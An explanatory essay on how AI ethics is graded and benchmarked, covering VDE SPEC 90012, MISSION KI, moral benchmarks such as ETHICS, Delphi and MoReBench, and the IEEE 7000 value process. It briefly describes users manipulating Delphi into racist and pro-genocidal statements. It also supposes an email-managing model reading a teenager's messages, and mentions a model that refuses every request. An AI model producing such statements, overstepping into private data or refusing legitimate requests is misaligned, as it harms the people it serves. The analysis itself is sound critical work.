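Anchors apply only within a criterion, and the grades are then averaged across criteria. Privacy has three criteria, and the first consists of a single question, whether the organisation complies with the EU's data protection law. A company that admits it doesn't comply gets a G on that criterion, but if it gets As on the other two, its average is (6 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2, which is a C for privacy.

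### Averages, minimums and weights

An invented example shows how much the result depends on the method of combining scores. Two products have scores from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) on four privacy indicators. The fourth indicator is how well the product prevents outsiders from extracting personal data.

| | Product P | Product Q |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on the four indicators | 4, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
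| Average with equal weights | 3.25 | 3 |
| Average with half the weight on the fourth indicator | 2.5 | 3 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 3 |

P wins with equal weights and loses under the other two rules, although the evidence about both products is the same. Averaging lets good consent forms and documentation make up for a leak. A patient whose medical records are in the model may reject that trade-off, and no further measurement would show that the patient is wrong.

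The AI Ethics Impact Group had recommended against averaging. It argued that all the indicators are necessary for an ethical system, so a good result on one cannot offset a bad result on another. For example, checking a system for bias has no effect if the company does nothing about what it finds. The group therefore wanted minimum requirements for each grade, which all stakeholders would negotiate. The 2022 specification used averages instead, without explaining why, and kept only the negative anchors as a limited form of minimum.

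The group acknowledged that, with minimums, a maker would have little incentive to improve one indicator if another still kept the grade low, and suggested adding a "+" for extra effort. Minimums can also give a minor fault too much influence. The 2022 specification counts ecological sustainability as part of fairness, so if the lowest indicator determined the grade, a maker without detailed knowledge of how its electronic waste is processed would get a G for fairness, however fairly its product treated people.

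Criteria are weighted equally, as are the indicators within each criterion, so an indicator counts for less when its criterion has more of them. Fairness has three criteria: fairness during development, with seven indicators; working conditions and the supply chain, with two; and ecology, with three. Before rounding, whether the maker has analysed its data for harmful bias determines 1/3 × 1/7, or 1/21, of the fairness grade. Whether it monitors working conditions in its supply chain determines 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6, three and a half times as much. A maker that had done nothing about bias could still get a C for fairness by scoring A on labour and ecology.

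Supply chains may deserve that much weight, but the consortium never had to defend it, because the weight results from how many questions happen to be under each heading.

### Five letters instead of one

The specification does not combine the five grades into an overall score. Doing so would require weighing values such as privacy and transparency against each other, and buyers can reasonably disagree about the weights. A hospital might choose the product with the best privacy grade, while a court might put transparency first. Separate grades also stop a maker from using four As to hide a G for reliability.

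A buyer comparing two products then has to decide how much each value matters, unless one product is at least as good as the other on all five. A large company can pay someone to study the indicators behind each letter, but a small business or a consumer will probably have to rely on the letters.

The letters also don't show whether a product is good enough for its intended use. In the 2020 report, software that predicts reoffending would get the same grades whether it was used by a parole board or by a prison service planning support after release. The group therefore proposed a second step that assigns each use to one of five classes, according to how much harm the system could do and how far people depend on its decision. Uses in the lowest class would need no ethical assessment, and nobody should use an automated system for those in the highest. Regulators could require minimum grades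 for the riskier classes. The 2022 specification contains only the grading, and describes products independently of their risk.

The comparison with energy labels fails here. A fridge with a poor energy grade costs its owner more to run, but the owner can weigh that against a lower purchase price. When an employer buys a hiring tool with a poor fairness grade, most of the harm falls on applicants, who had no say in the purchase.

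### Later versions and a German pass mark

VDE still lists version 1.0 of the specification, but other projects have developed its approach further. The IEEE Standards Association (2024) announced a joint specification that merges the VDE specification with the framework of the organisation Positive AI and CertifAIEd, IEEE's ethics certification programme. The joint specification grades systems on six principles instead of passing or failing them, and its sponsors want to base an "AI Trust" label on it. An IEEE working group is turning it into a standard, P8000.1, with seven separate scores, and approved a first draft in April 2026.

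IEEE intends assessors to select criteria that suit regional norms, legal systems and cultural values. This answers the objection that ethics depends on context, but it makes scores harder to compare, since the same high fairness score may be based on different questions in different countries. Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand, who proposed a revised model in 2025, accept the same trade-off, arguing that even a shared blueprint needs different indicators for different uses. Their model adds principles, which guide action, between values and criteria. They tried it on a robot that surveys radiological hazards and on a face-swapping system. These cases illustrate how to adapt the model, but they are not an independent test of it, because Hillerbrand also contributed to the 2020 report.

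Germany's voluntary MISSION KI quality standard of November 2025 adds a pass mark for AI systems below the high-risk threshold of the EU's AI Act. *MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, explains the procedure. A company describes how its system will be used and rates the need for protection on each criterion as high, moderate or low. It then grades the system on each criterion from A to D, using a catalogue of questions based partly on VDE SPEC 90012. A criterion with a high protection need requires an A, and the system passes only if every criterion reaches its minimum grade.

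This is closer to what the AI Ethics Impact Group recommended, because a high rating on one criterion can't make up for a poor rating on another. The standard also takes account of context. For software that distributes electricity, non-discrimination matters little, but operators and regulators need to understand the system's decisions. However, the company analyses the protection needs itself, and outside validation is optional. A company can therefore lower its own pass mark by rating a need as moderate when it should be high. The standard limits this freedom somewhat by setting conditions for leaving values out and by requiring a reliability assessment in every case.

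A pass means the documented measures appear appropriate to the needs identified. It does not quantify the remaining risk, and it lapses if the company significantly changes the system or its purpose.

### IEEE 7001 and AI Verify

IEEE 7001 covers only transparency, but it sets separate levels for each of its five groups of people, from 0 (no transparency) to 5. A care robot might reach level 4 for accident investigators and level 1 for the woman who lives with it. Averaging these levels would hide that she can't find out why the robot acted as it did. But describing one value now takes five numbers, and someone still has to decide which level each group needs.

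Singapore's AI Verify, a government-backed testing framework launched in 2022, combines software tests with checks on a company's processes, covering 11 principles. It doesn't set ethical standards or a pass mark. The company gets a report on its system, and readers have to judge whether the results are acceptable. VDE SPEC 90012 also leaves the pass mark open, whereas MISSION KI ties it to a protection need that the company has rated.

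### Who uses the ratings

Organisations have produced many more tools and labels than evidence about their effects. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) counted 938 tools in the OECD's catalogue as of July 2025, 24 of them trust or quality marks. The marks mostly address the testing and operation of finished systems, with less attention to design and data collection. They most often target data scientists, developers and business leaders. Few target policymakers or the public sector, even though the 2020 report called for a label that citizens and consumers could understand at a glance.

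Papademas and colleagues counted entries using the OECD's own classifications, so their study shows what the marks are meant to cover, but not how many products carry one or whether buyers choose differently because of it. They list the influence of trust marks on developers as a question for further research.

There is little other data on use. The IEEE Standards Association reported in 2024 that 167 people in 28 countries had become authorised CertifAIEd assessors, but this figure doesn't measure how many systems they have assessed. The OECD entry for MISSION KI lists no use cases, but users have to submit these themselves, so their absence is only weak evidence that nobody uses the standard.

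Promoters nevertheless expect buyers to rely on the results. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) presents MISSION KI as a way for small companies to document quality in public tenders and for procurement agencies to compare products by uniform criteria. Agencies should be careful with such comparisons, because two companies may have passed with different protection needs. VDE also has a commercial interest in the standard, which it helped to write. Its *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) offers companies help with their assessments. Private labels raise a similar concern. Gornet and Maxwell note that companies and associations can set up their own labels faster than certification to a standard, and that private certification serves partly to improve a product's commercial prospects.

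The 2022 specification also reports no trial in which separate teams graded the same product, so it gives no evidence that assessors agree. Such a trial would have to compare the teams' answers on every indicator, because averages can hide disagreement. For example, if one team gives two indicators an A and a G, and another gives both a D, both teams report a D for the criterion.

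## Tests of moral judgement in language models

An assessor using VDE SPEC 90012 looks mostly at what a maker did and documented. Researchers have also tried to measure ethics more directly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of moral questions with a rule for scoring a language model's answers. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated language models' ethical competence. They criticise the field for concentrating on whether models match human judgements about carefully chosen scenarios.

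### From a scenario to a score

Some researchers derive test scenarios from moral theories such as utilitarianism, as Shaw and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* Others take them from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. People then judge each scenario, and their judgements serve as the correct answers. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of language models' self-assessments, gives a sample question: is it more moral for a girl to tell a classmate that she seems to have gained weight, or for a teenage girl to stare at a disfigured woman in the street?

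The best-known early benchmark is ETHICS, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It has more than 130,000 examples on justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. For the short commonsense scenarios, paid online workers described someone doing something clearly wrong, then something not clearly wrong. The team kept a scenario if at least four of five other workers agreed on its label. For longer scenarios from Reddit, it required at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. The team also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing.

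A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly, but in some parts of ETHICS it gets credit only if it answers every question in a related group correctly. Random guesses on four yes-or-no questions are all correct about 6% of the time. The best model in 2020 averaged 71% on the ordinary test and 48% on a harder version. GPT-3, which was given only a few sample answers instead of being trained on the dataset, averaged 39% and 32%.

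### Delphi and the majority vote

In 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put a model called Delphi online, where anyone could type in a situation and get a moral verdict. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe training it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements, including some from ETHICS. Delphi could handle small changes of context. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child OK, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On examples it had not seen, it matched the answer key 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3.

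The public soon found stranger answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15 million as okay and $15 billion as wasteful. Users also got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. The 92.8% figure came from testing Delphi on examples from the same sources as its training data, so it was a poor guide to how Delphi would answer people trying to catch it out.

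Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object to the answers treated as correct. Some of the judgements are not moral, such as Delphi's judgement that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy. According to Talat and colleagues, three crowdworkers assessed each example, and the majority view counted as correct. Where the source datasets gave details of their annotators, most were white and lived in the United States.

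Talat and colleagues also argue that averaging opinions cannot establish what is right. When a crowd guessed the weight of an ox in a contest, the average was close to the true weight, which anyone could check with a scale. Nobody can check a moral judgement that way, and majorities have supported slavery and discrimination against Roma.

Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes people's moral judgements rather than prescribing them. They accept that a model trained on crowdsourced judgements can absorb shared prejudices, and they would add general principles of justice to correct for this. But a user who types in a situation and reads "It's wrong" has received a verdict. An honest description would be closer to "most of the US crowdworkers we asked would probably call this wrong".

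### What a majority label hides

Suppose a scenario reads: "I was worried about my 15-year-old daughter, so I read her messages and never told her." Of 100 annotators, 60 call this wrong and 40 don't. If the test scores answers against the majority label, a model that answers "not wrong" gets no credit, although 40 annotators agree with it. If the format allows only two answers, a model also gets no credit for saying that people disagree, even though that answer describes the evidence most accurately.

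On a benchmark full of such scenarios, a model that always sided with the majority would score 100%, while the average annotator would score 60%. The model would appear better at ethics than people, even though it could only predict the more popular answer. The label also omits people's reasons. Some of the 60 may object to reading the messages, and others only to keeping it secret.

With few annotators, the label depends partly on luck. If three people drawn at random from this population vote, the chance that the majority says "wrong" is:

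0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The label in the answer key would therefore be "not wrong" about one time in three. ETHICS has a stricter rule, which requires four out of five annotators to agree, but five randomly chosen annotators would still agree that strongly about 42% of the time, and the scenario would then count as clear-cut. In about a fifth of those cases, its label would be "not wrong". Requiring 95% agreement among 100 voters would almost certainly exclude the scenario.

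The correct answer also depends on where the annotators are recruited. Suppose 80 of the 100 come from a country where 70% call the parent's behaviour wrong, and 20 come from a country where 20% do. That makes 56 + 4 = 60 votes for "wrong". With 50 annotators from each country, there would be 35 + 10 = 45 votes, and the correct answer would be "not wrong".

A benchmark can also test whether models can identify scenarios on which people disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 Reddit scenarios in which each side had received 40–60% of the vote, assigned them no correct answer, and tested whether models could tell them apart from clear cases. The best model scored 69% on a measure where chance is 50%.

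### The argument that nobody can benchmark ethics

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is cannot exist. Their main argument has four steps:

1. A benchmark combines a dataset with a metric, and it makes sense only if there is a correct answer to compare the model's output with.
2. For a moral question, the correct answer would have to be a moral fact that holds whatever anybody thinks and that people are able to discover. Philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist.
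3. Researchers therefore use people's opinions as the answer key. But these show only what people say they would do or accept, and it doesn't follow that a machine ought to act accordingly.
4. The score measures agreement with the values of the people chosen, so researchers should talk about values instead of ethics and state whose values they mean.

LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It resembles the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that philosophers use such dilemmas to expose conflicts between moral theories and intuitions. The dilemmas have no right answer by design, so a model cannot pass or fail them.

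The second step is weaker than the conclusion requires. LaCroix and Luccioni cite philosophers who think that moral statements only express emotions, and others who think that all such statements are false. But they argue only that researchers should not assume that moral facts exist, not that there are none. This shows that nobody has established that a benchmark measures ethics, not that no benchmark could.

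Defenders can also point to clear cases, where people agree even if philosophers cannot explain why. When Indian annotators relabelled the short commonsense scenarios in ETHICS, their majority label matched the existing one 93.9% of the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings. Jiang and colleagues add that collecting moral judgements is useful whether or not moral facts exist. The judgements might help people discover the facts or, if there are none, describe a morality that many people share.

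This is a good reason to test models on clear cases. A model that labels kicking a dog for fun as acceptable has a serious fault on almost any moral view. But the researchers obtained the agreement partly by removing scenarios on which people disagreed, so a high score doesn't show how a model handles those. People can also agree and be wrong, as the example of slavery shows.

Another reply is to accept the conclusion but keep the benchmark. If its makers state whose judgements they used, two assessors can check a claim such as "agrees with the majority of annotators in these three countries on 95% of these scenarios". The ETHICS paper discloses that its labels came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, although its title refers to "shared human values". Buijsman and Veluwenkamp mention the impossibility claim but still think assessors can justify a metric by asking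 what purpose the concept serves in a given context. On that approach, a chatbot for bereaved people and one for tax advice might need different moral tests.

LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that no dataset can cover the endless rare situations in the real world, and that a mistake in one of them could do great harm. This is true, and would be even if everyone agreed on the moral facts. But it applies to any test based on a sample, including NIST's tests of face recognition. It limits what a pass can guarantee without making measurement impossible.

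### Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

The first step of the argument, that a benchmark needs a correct answer, can also be challenged. Examiners routinely mark philosophy essays without requiring a particular conclusion. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied this idea in *MoReBench*, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging a model's reasoning. A criterion might concern whether the model identifies everyone affected, weighs conflicting considerations, or avoids recommending something illegal. Each has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A perfect response meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones.

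To check whether the criteria favoured one side, Chiu and colleagues had experts write good essays for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is decent evidence that the criteria are neutral overall, though they could still favour one side on individual dilemmas. The criteria probably also require more than a good short answer contains, since the experts' essays, at about 500 words, got little more than half marks.

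Another language model marks the responses. Two human experts agreed well about which criteria a response had met, with a kappa of 0.75 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). In its worst category, the automated marker scored about 76% against one expert's labels. Chiu and colleagues chose it because it cost $1.91 to run on their trial, compared with $156.12 for a marker that scored about one point higher. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* gives reason for caution about such markers, citing evidence that language models often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions.

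The 14 models in the main results satisfied 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those on weighing considerations against each other. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same company. Chiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models satisfy more criteria because they write out more of their reasoning, and therefore also report scores corrected for length.

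In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the benchmark underestimates the models. Its instructions require criteria that most good answers would meet, but many criteria include extra conditions, such as requiring a proposal to be both "suitable and humane". Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 criteria and rewrite those that were too specific, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. They changed 44% of the criteria, then scored the same responses again. The table shows six of the 13 models.

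| Model | Score with the original criteria | Score with the rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |

The average for all 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. If a standard had set the pass mark at 80, every model would have failed with the original criteria and passed with the rewritten ones.

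Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models reason about morality much better than the original scores suggested. They also gave some models the experts' task of writing criteria. The criteria from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the points in the experts' versions, and those from four small models covered 81% to 86%. The small models' ordinary answers had scored only 54% to 58%, so these models apparently recognised many considerations that they did not raise when answering.

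But the rewritten test may be too easy. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scores about as well as GPT-5.4 on it, so the test isn't much use for choosing between models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also helped rewrite the test and were then scored on it, although scores rose by similar amounts for models that didn't help.

Scoring a model's reasoning removes the need for a correct verdict, but someone still has to decide what good reasoning includes. The people who decided this for MoReBench were mostly men, and more than 80% came from the United States, Britain or Canada. LaCroix and Luccioni's question about whose values count therefore applies to the scoring criteria too.

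### Wording, and the gap between answers and actions

A model can change its verdict when the wording changes but the morally relevant facts don't. Hendrycks and colleagues gave a model trained on ETHICS a scenario in which the narrator advised a woman to be sterilised "to improve the gene pool". The model assigned a 55% probability that this was clearly wrong when the woman was named Lauren, but 46% when she was named Ruth, which reversed its verdict. Another model rated "My cup is half full" as more pleasant than "My cup is half empty".

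Those models date from 2020, but newer ones have a similar weakness. As Zhu and Lazar report, Shaw and colleagues found in 2026 that incidental emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in scenarios with little ambiguity. Testing only one version of each question would hide this. A tester could instead ask each question in several equivalent wordings and report how often the verdict stayed the same. That would measure reliability without anyone having to decide which verdict is right.

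Even a model with stable answers may not act on them. A skilled fraudster knows what other people consider wrong and could do well on ETHICS. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants resolved moral dilemmas differently when reading them as text than when they had to act in virtual reality.

Zhu and Lazar limit their conclusion about language models to structured dilemmas. They accept that a model could do well on these and still fail in messier settings, where it has to work out for itself what matters. They cite a benchmark based on first-person video, on which models were far worse than people at understanding social norms. A model that can list every objection to reading a teenager's messages might still read them when it manages the family's email and nobody has raised the issue. A tester would have to give the model access to such an account and watch what it does.

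### Turning such a test into a standard

The benchmarks described so far come from universities, companies and non-profit institutes, not standards bodies. A standards committee that wanted to adopt one could require a model to reach a stated level of agreement with a named group of people on a fixed set of questions. It could not require the model to "give morally sound answers", because no auditor could verify that. The committee would have to choose the group, the wording of the questions, the marker and the pass mark, and keep some questions secret so that developers could not train on them. Chiu and colleagues already withhold half of their dilemmas for this reason.

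AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, scores models on defined hazards, such as responses that help someone commit a violent crime, without trying to establish moral truth. A marker decides only whether a response fits the written definition, which is much easier to agree on than whether the response is ethical. MLCommons still made value choices when it decided which hazards to include and where to draw the line. A hazard test also covers only part of ethics, since a model that refused every request would produce no hazardous responses but would fail to help users with legitimate requests.

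## IEEE 7000: a procedure for finding and tracing values

IEEE 7000-2021 sets out how a design team should find the values at stake in its product, rank them and turn them into technical requirements. The team works out what those values are, so the standards committee does not have to decide whose moral answers count as correct, as it would if it were standardising a moral benchmark. According to an extract on GlobalSpec, an online catalogue of standards, IEEE 7000 gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy.

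### *Ethically Aligned Design* and the origins of IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000 came from the same IEEE initiative as *Ethically Aligned Design*, a discussion document first published in December 2016 that gave engineers principles such as transparency and accountability. IEEE approved the project for the standard in June 2016 and the finished text five years later (IEEE, 2021). ISO and IEC then adopted the text through a fast-track procedure as *Standard model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022).

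Ali Hessami chaired the working group, and Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna, was vice-chair. Spiekermann calls the method "value-based engineering" and has co-written much of the research on it. A forerunner, *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), set out 14 process requirements and 20 recommendations, but said that nobody knew whether the approach would succeed. The group tested a 2018 draft in case studies and spent another two years revising it. According to an article in Technology and Society, one difficulty was explaining terms such as "virtues" and "personal maxims" to engineers.

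### Describing the product and the people it affects

Suppose a company wants to sell schools a chatbot that helps pupils aged 11 to 14 with their homework. Under IEEE 7000, the team first describes how and where people will use it. Pupils will work at home in the evening, often on a tablet they share with a sibling. Teachers will get a weekly summary of who is stuck on what. Another company will supply the underlying language model.

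The team also identifies the stakeholders. Pupils, teachers and parents are obvious, but siblings, private tutors who may lose work, and the school's child-protection officer are easier to overlook.

In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) explain that the analysis must extend to a company's main suppliers, who have to give access to their systems. The supplier of a large language model might well refuse. When a supplier refuses, Spiekermann and Winkler expect some companies to change suppliers or build the component themselves.

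A specialist called a Value Lead guides the work. This person needs to know moral philosophy and understand system development. Engineers and managers share responsibility for ethics with the Value Lead.

### Finding values with three ethical theories

The team and representatives of the stakeholders then consider three questions, each based on an ethical theory.

| Theory | Question | Possible answers for the tutor |
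|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences | What benefits and harms would follow if people used the system on a large scale? | Pupils with no help at home catch up; a leak exposes thousands of children's conversations |
| Virtue ethics, which concerns good character | How would the system affect people's character in the long term? | Pupils lose the patience to work at a hard problem |
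| Duty ethics, which concerns principles that hold whatever the consequences | Which principles affected by the system does the team want to preserve in society? | Nobody should mislead a child about whether she is talking to a person |

If the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on it.

The theories serve as prompts, so people with different moral views can work through the list together. Nobody has to accept utilitarianism to answer the first question, for example. But used this way, the theories no longer rule anything out. A strict follower of duty ethics would say that the company must never mislead a child, whereas here honesty is one value among many for the team to rank.

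Spiekermann and Winkler advise against starting from a ready-made list of values. In their example, students assessed a location-tracking system for older customers of a fashion shop. One group, which had read a list of principles that included privacy, named privacy as the most important concern. Another group, which had not read the list but had visited the shop and talked to customers, concluded that customers cared most about getting help quickly. Because the second group had also done this research, the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the list. However, the standard itself has an annex of typical ethical values.

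In three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average, so the team has to group them under core values, which are things people want for their own sake, such as privacy. The value qualities of a core value are the concrete forms it takes in this setting. With the tutor, for example, one quality of privacy might be that a pupil can ask a "stupid" question without her teacher seeing it. The team then consults the law and philosophical literature to add qualities that nobody mentioned, since few pupils could list everything that data protection law covers.

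### Ranking the values

Suppose the team identifies learning, privacy and child safety as the core values. Executives and stakeholder representatives rank them using seven criteria. These include whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether the organisation uses people merely as a means, whether its leaders can take responsibility for the ranking, and whether the system preserves the environment as far as possible. The organisation must also consider existing ethical guidelines. Spiekermann and Winkler think this step could move privacy above helpfulness in the shop example, or at least high enough for the system to comply with the law.

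Ranking core values mostly postpones the conflict between them, although the procedure is said not to treat them as trade-offs. If learning ranks first and privacy second, it still isn't clear whether a teacher may read a pupil's conversation to see where the pupil went wrong. The criteria can also conflict, and the list gives them no weights.

### From values to requirements and design

The team next turns each value quality into one or more ethical value requirements, which can be technical or organisational. For the tutor, one requirement might be that teachers can see which topics a pupil finds hard but cannot read her conversations. Another might be that pupils understand who can see what they write. The team can add a threshold to this second requirement, for instance that nine out of ten 11-year-olds in a trial correctly answer who can see what they write.

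Spiekermann and Winkler suggest that testers and certifiers could later use these thresholds. The thresholds are the closest the procedure comes to requiring a result, but the company sets them itself, so if it expects only 60% of pupils to understand, it can set the threshold at 60%.

Some requirements need a management decision, such as appointing an employee to answer schools' questions about privacy. For technical requirements, the team identifies threats that could prevent the system from meeting them and designs a control against each. Where health, security or another critical value is at stake, the team also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, uses these estimates to choose controls, and documents the remaining risk. Child safety would probably need this fuller analysis.

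### The Value Register and what an auditor can check

The team records its decisions in a Value Register, which numbers each link from a core value to a control. Part of the tutor's register might look like this:

| Number | Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Core value | Privacy |
| 2.1 | Value quality | Pupils can ask a question without a teacher seeing it |
| 2.1.1 | Ethical value requirement | Teachers see difficult topics but not conversations |
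| 2.1.1.1 | Threat | A teacher opens a conversation from the weekly summary |
| 2.1.1.1.1 | Control | Teachers' accounts have no access to conversations |

After release, the team can record whether the control worked and add any values it missed. An auditor can compare the register with the team's other records, but much of its content depends on judgement.

| Stage | What an auditor can check | What remains a judgement |
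|---|---|---|
| Context | The team described the use and listed the stakeholders | Whether the list omits someone important |
| Finding values | Stakeholders considered all three questions, and the team recorded their answers | Who can speak for a group, and which answers express the same value |
| Ranking | Leaders and stakeholder representatives took part and applied the criteria | Whether the order is right |
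| Requirements | Every value quality has a requirement | Whether the requirement captures the value and the threshold is strict enough |
| Design | Every identified threat has a control | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Register | No link is missing | Whether the links make sense |

A simple program could find missing links, but it would not detect that the team had linked privacy to a control that does nothing to protect it, such as one that changes the colour of the login screen. Someone who understands both privacy and the product has to read the entries to find such errors.

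The conditions under which the work is done are also hard to enforce. Spiekermann and Winkler write that organisations must meet five conditions, including enough time for the work and commitment from the top. These come from the standard's introduction, which is not formally part of the standard. ISO/IEC/IEEE state there only that such policies make the standard easier to apply, so an auditor could not use the list to fail a company that gave its team too little time.

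### What the evaluations found

The main evaluation covers the search for values. In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) gave 71 information systems students one of three products to plan: an app for bike couriers, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine platform. The students first drew up a product roadmap, a plan of future features based on technology, competitors and customers' needs. After six hours of teaching on the three ethical theories, they analysed the same product again. The researchers counted only ideas that had not come up before. The telemedicine students worked in teams, so the averages are for 54 individuals or teams.

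| Average per individual or team | Roadmap | Added by the ethical theories |
|---|---|---|
| Potential harms | 0 | 10.0 |
| Ideas about values | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Stakeholder groups | 2.3 | 4.9 |

The most striking result, ten harms in the second task against none in the roadmap, is the weakest evidence for the theories, because only the second task told students to look for harms. A comparison group told to list harms but taught no philosophy would have shown how much the theories contributed. The students also all did the roadmap first, so they knew the product better by the second task. However, leaving out repeated ideas lowered the second task's count.

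The three theories did lead students to different ideas. Of the 47 character traits in the results, 44 came from virtue ethics. Utilitarianism produced the most ideas about values, an average of 9.3, compared with 5.9 for virtue ethics and 2.5 for duty ethics. But students always applied utilitarianism first and duty ethics last, which left them fewer new ideas to add with duty ethics.

The study also contains evidence about reliability, although it was not designed to test it. On average, only about 40% of the people or teams working on a product raised any given value idea from its ethical analysis. Bednar and Spiekermann treat this as a sign of originality. It also means that two people can answer the same questions about the same product and produce quite different lists, which matters for a standard. Sorting the ideas also took judgement. Two coders labelled all the courier and teddy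 bear ideas using a shared set of categories, with kappas of 0.65 and 0.69 before they discussed their disagreements.

Nearly everyone overlooked the environment, which accounted for 1.1% of the value ideas from the ethical analysis. The study counted people's ideas but couldn't show whether they led to better systems, because nobody built any of the products.

Promoters have overstated these results. IEEE's 2021 launch announcement, *IEEE Launches New Standard to Address Ethical Concerns During Systems Design* (published by I-Connect007), reported that test users found ten issues each and called this a "massive improvement" on roadmaps. The figure matches the students' average. Spiekermann and Winkler, citing what appears to be an earlier version of the study, write that the method detects ten times as many harms as ordinary approaches. The published study contains no such ratio, because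 the roadmaps listed no harms.

In one case study, the chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform estimated that the method would change 80–85% of how one designs a system, and said he would use it again. In another, managers at a telemedicine company had settled the business purpose before the analysis and were less willing to change it. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) applied the method to an existing career-counselling chatbot, using its conversations to identify which values it undermined.

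Much of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the standard. Winkler also belonged to the working group, and Bednar was Spiekermann's doctoral student. None of these studies compared a finished product built under IEEE 7000 with one built without it.

### Following every step and still causing harm

Suppose the tutor's team never invited a child-protection officer or identified child safety as a core value. It ranked privacy first and stopped all adults from reading the conversations. A pupil tells the tutor that someone at home is hurting her, and no adult finds out. The team could still have passed every check in the middle column of the audit table.

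A critic can therefore object that conformity is evidence of effort, not of results, and may make a harmful product look respectable. IEEE's general notices, which apply to all its standards, disclaim any guarantee of safety and warn that following a standard does not amount to complying with the law. A company can also steer the process through its choice of stakeholders. One ranking criterion is that stakeholders agree the system is good for society, but a company selling software that monitors pupils could consult head teachers who want it and leave out pupils who object.

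Defenders can reply that a recorded decision is easier to challenge. After the incident, an investigator could open the Value Register and find no entry about abuse, an entry with a control that failed, or an entry showing that the company knew about the risk and accepted it. Each finding would call for a different remedy and could change who is to blame. Without records, the company could claim whichever version suited it.

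This advantage depends on who can read the register. Spiekermann and Winkler describe the register as a way for organisations to demonstrate compliance and remember their reasons. A parent can't challenge an entry she has never seen, and an investigator usually arrives after the harm has happened. A frank register also lists known dangers that a claimant's lawyer could use in court, which gives the company a reason to write less. Employers in New York had a similar reason not to publish unfavourable audits.

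A school could help by demanding to see the register before it buys the tutor, because little else obliges the company to show it to anyone. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) classifies the IEEE 7000 series as voluntary and centred on developers, with only partial coverage of deployment and monitoring. A few fixed requirements would also help, such as a rule that any chatbot for children must respond to reports of abuse. The team would then have to address that danger even if no stakeholder mentioned it.

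### CertifAIEd: fixed criteria and scores

IEEE's certification programme, CertifAIEd, does use fixed criteria. It covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE describes four phases for certifying a product. The parties first agree what the assessment will cover, then determine the product's ethical risks and which criteria apply. In the third phase they evaluate the evidence, and in the fourth a successful product receives a mark. *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics* describes the City of Vienna's use of the programme.

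IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency* (2022) sets out the top level of the transparency criteria. It carries a notice that it is not an IEEE standard, although Hessami was its technical editor. The criteria cover six factors that promote transparency, such as clear information about how a system operates, and three that hinder it, including fear of liability. For each factor, the document lists requirements and the evidence a company must supply. Assessors give a score from 1 to 5, and 3 is usually enough to pass. Systems with greater potential impact must meet more requirements.

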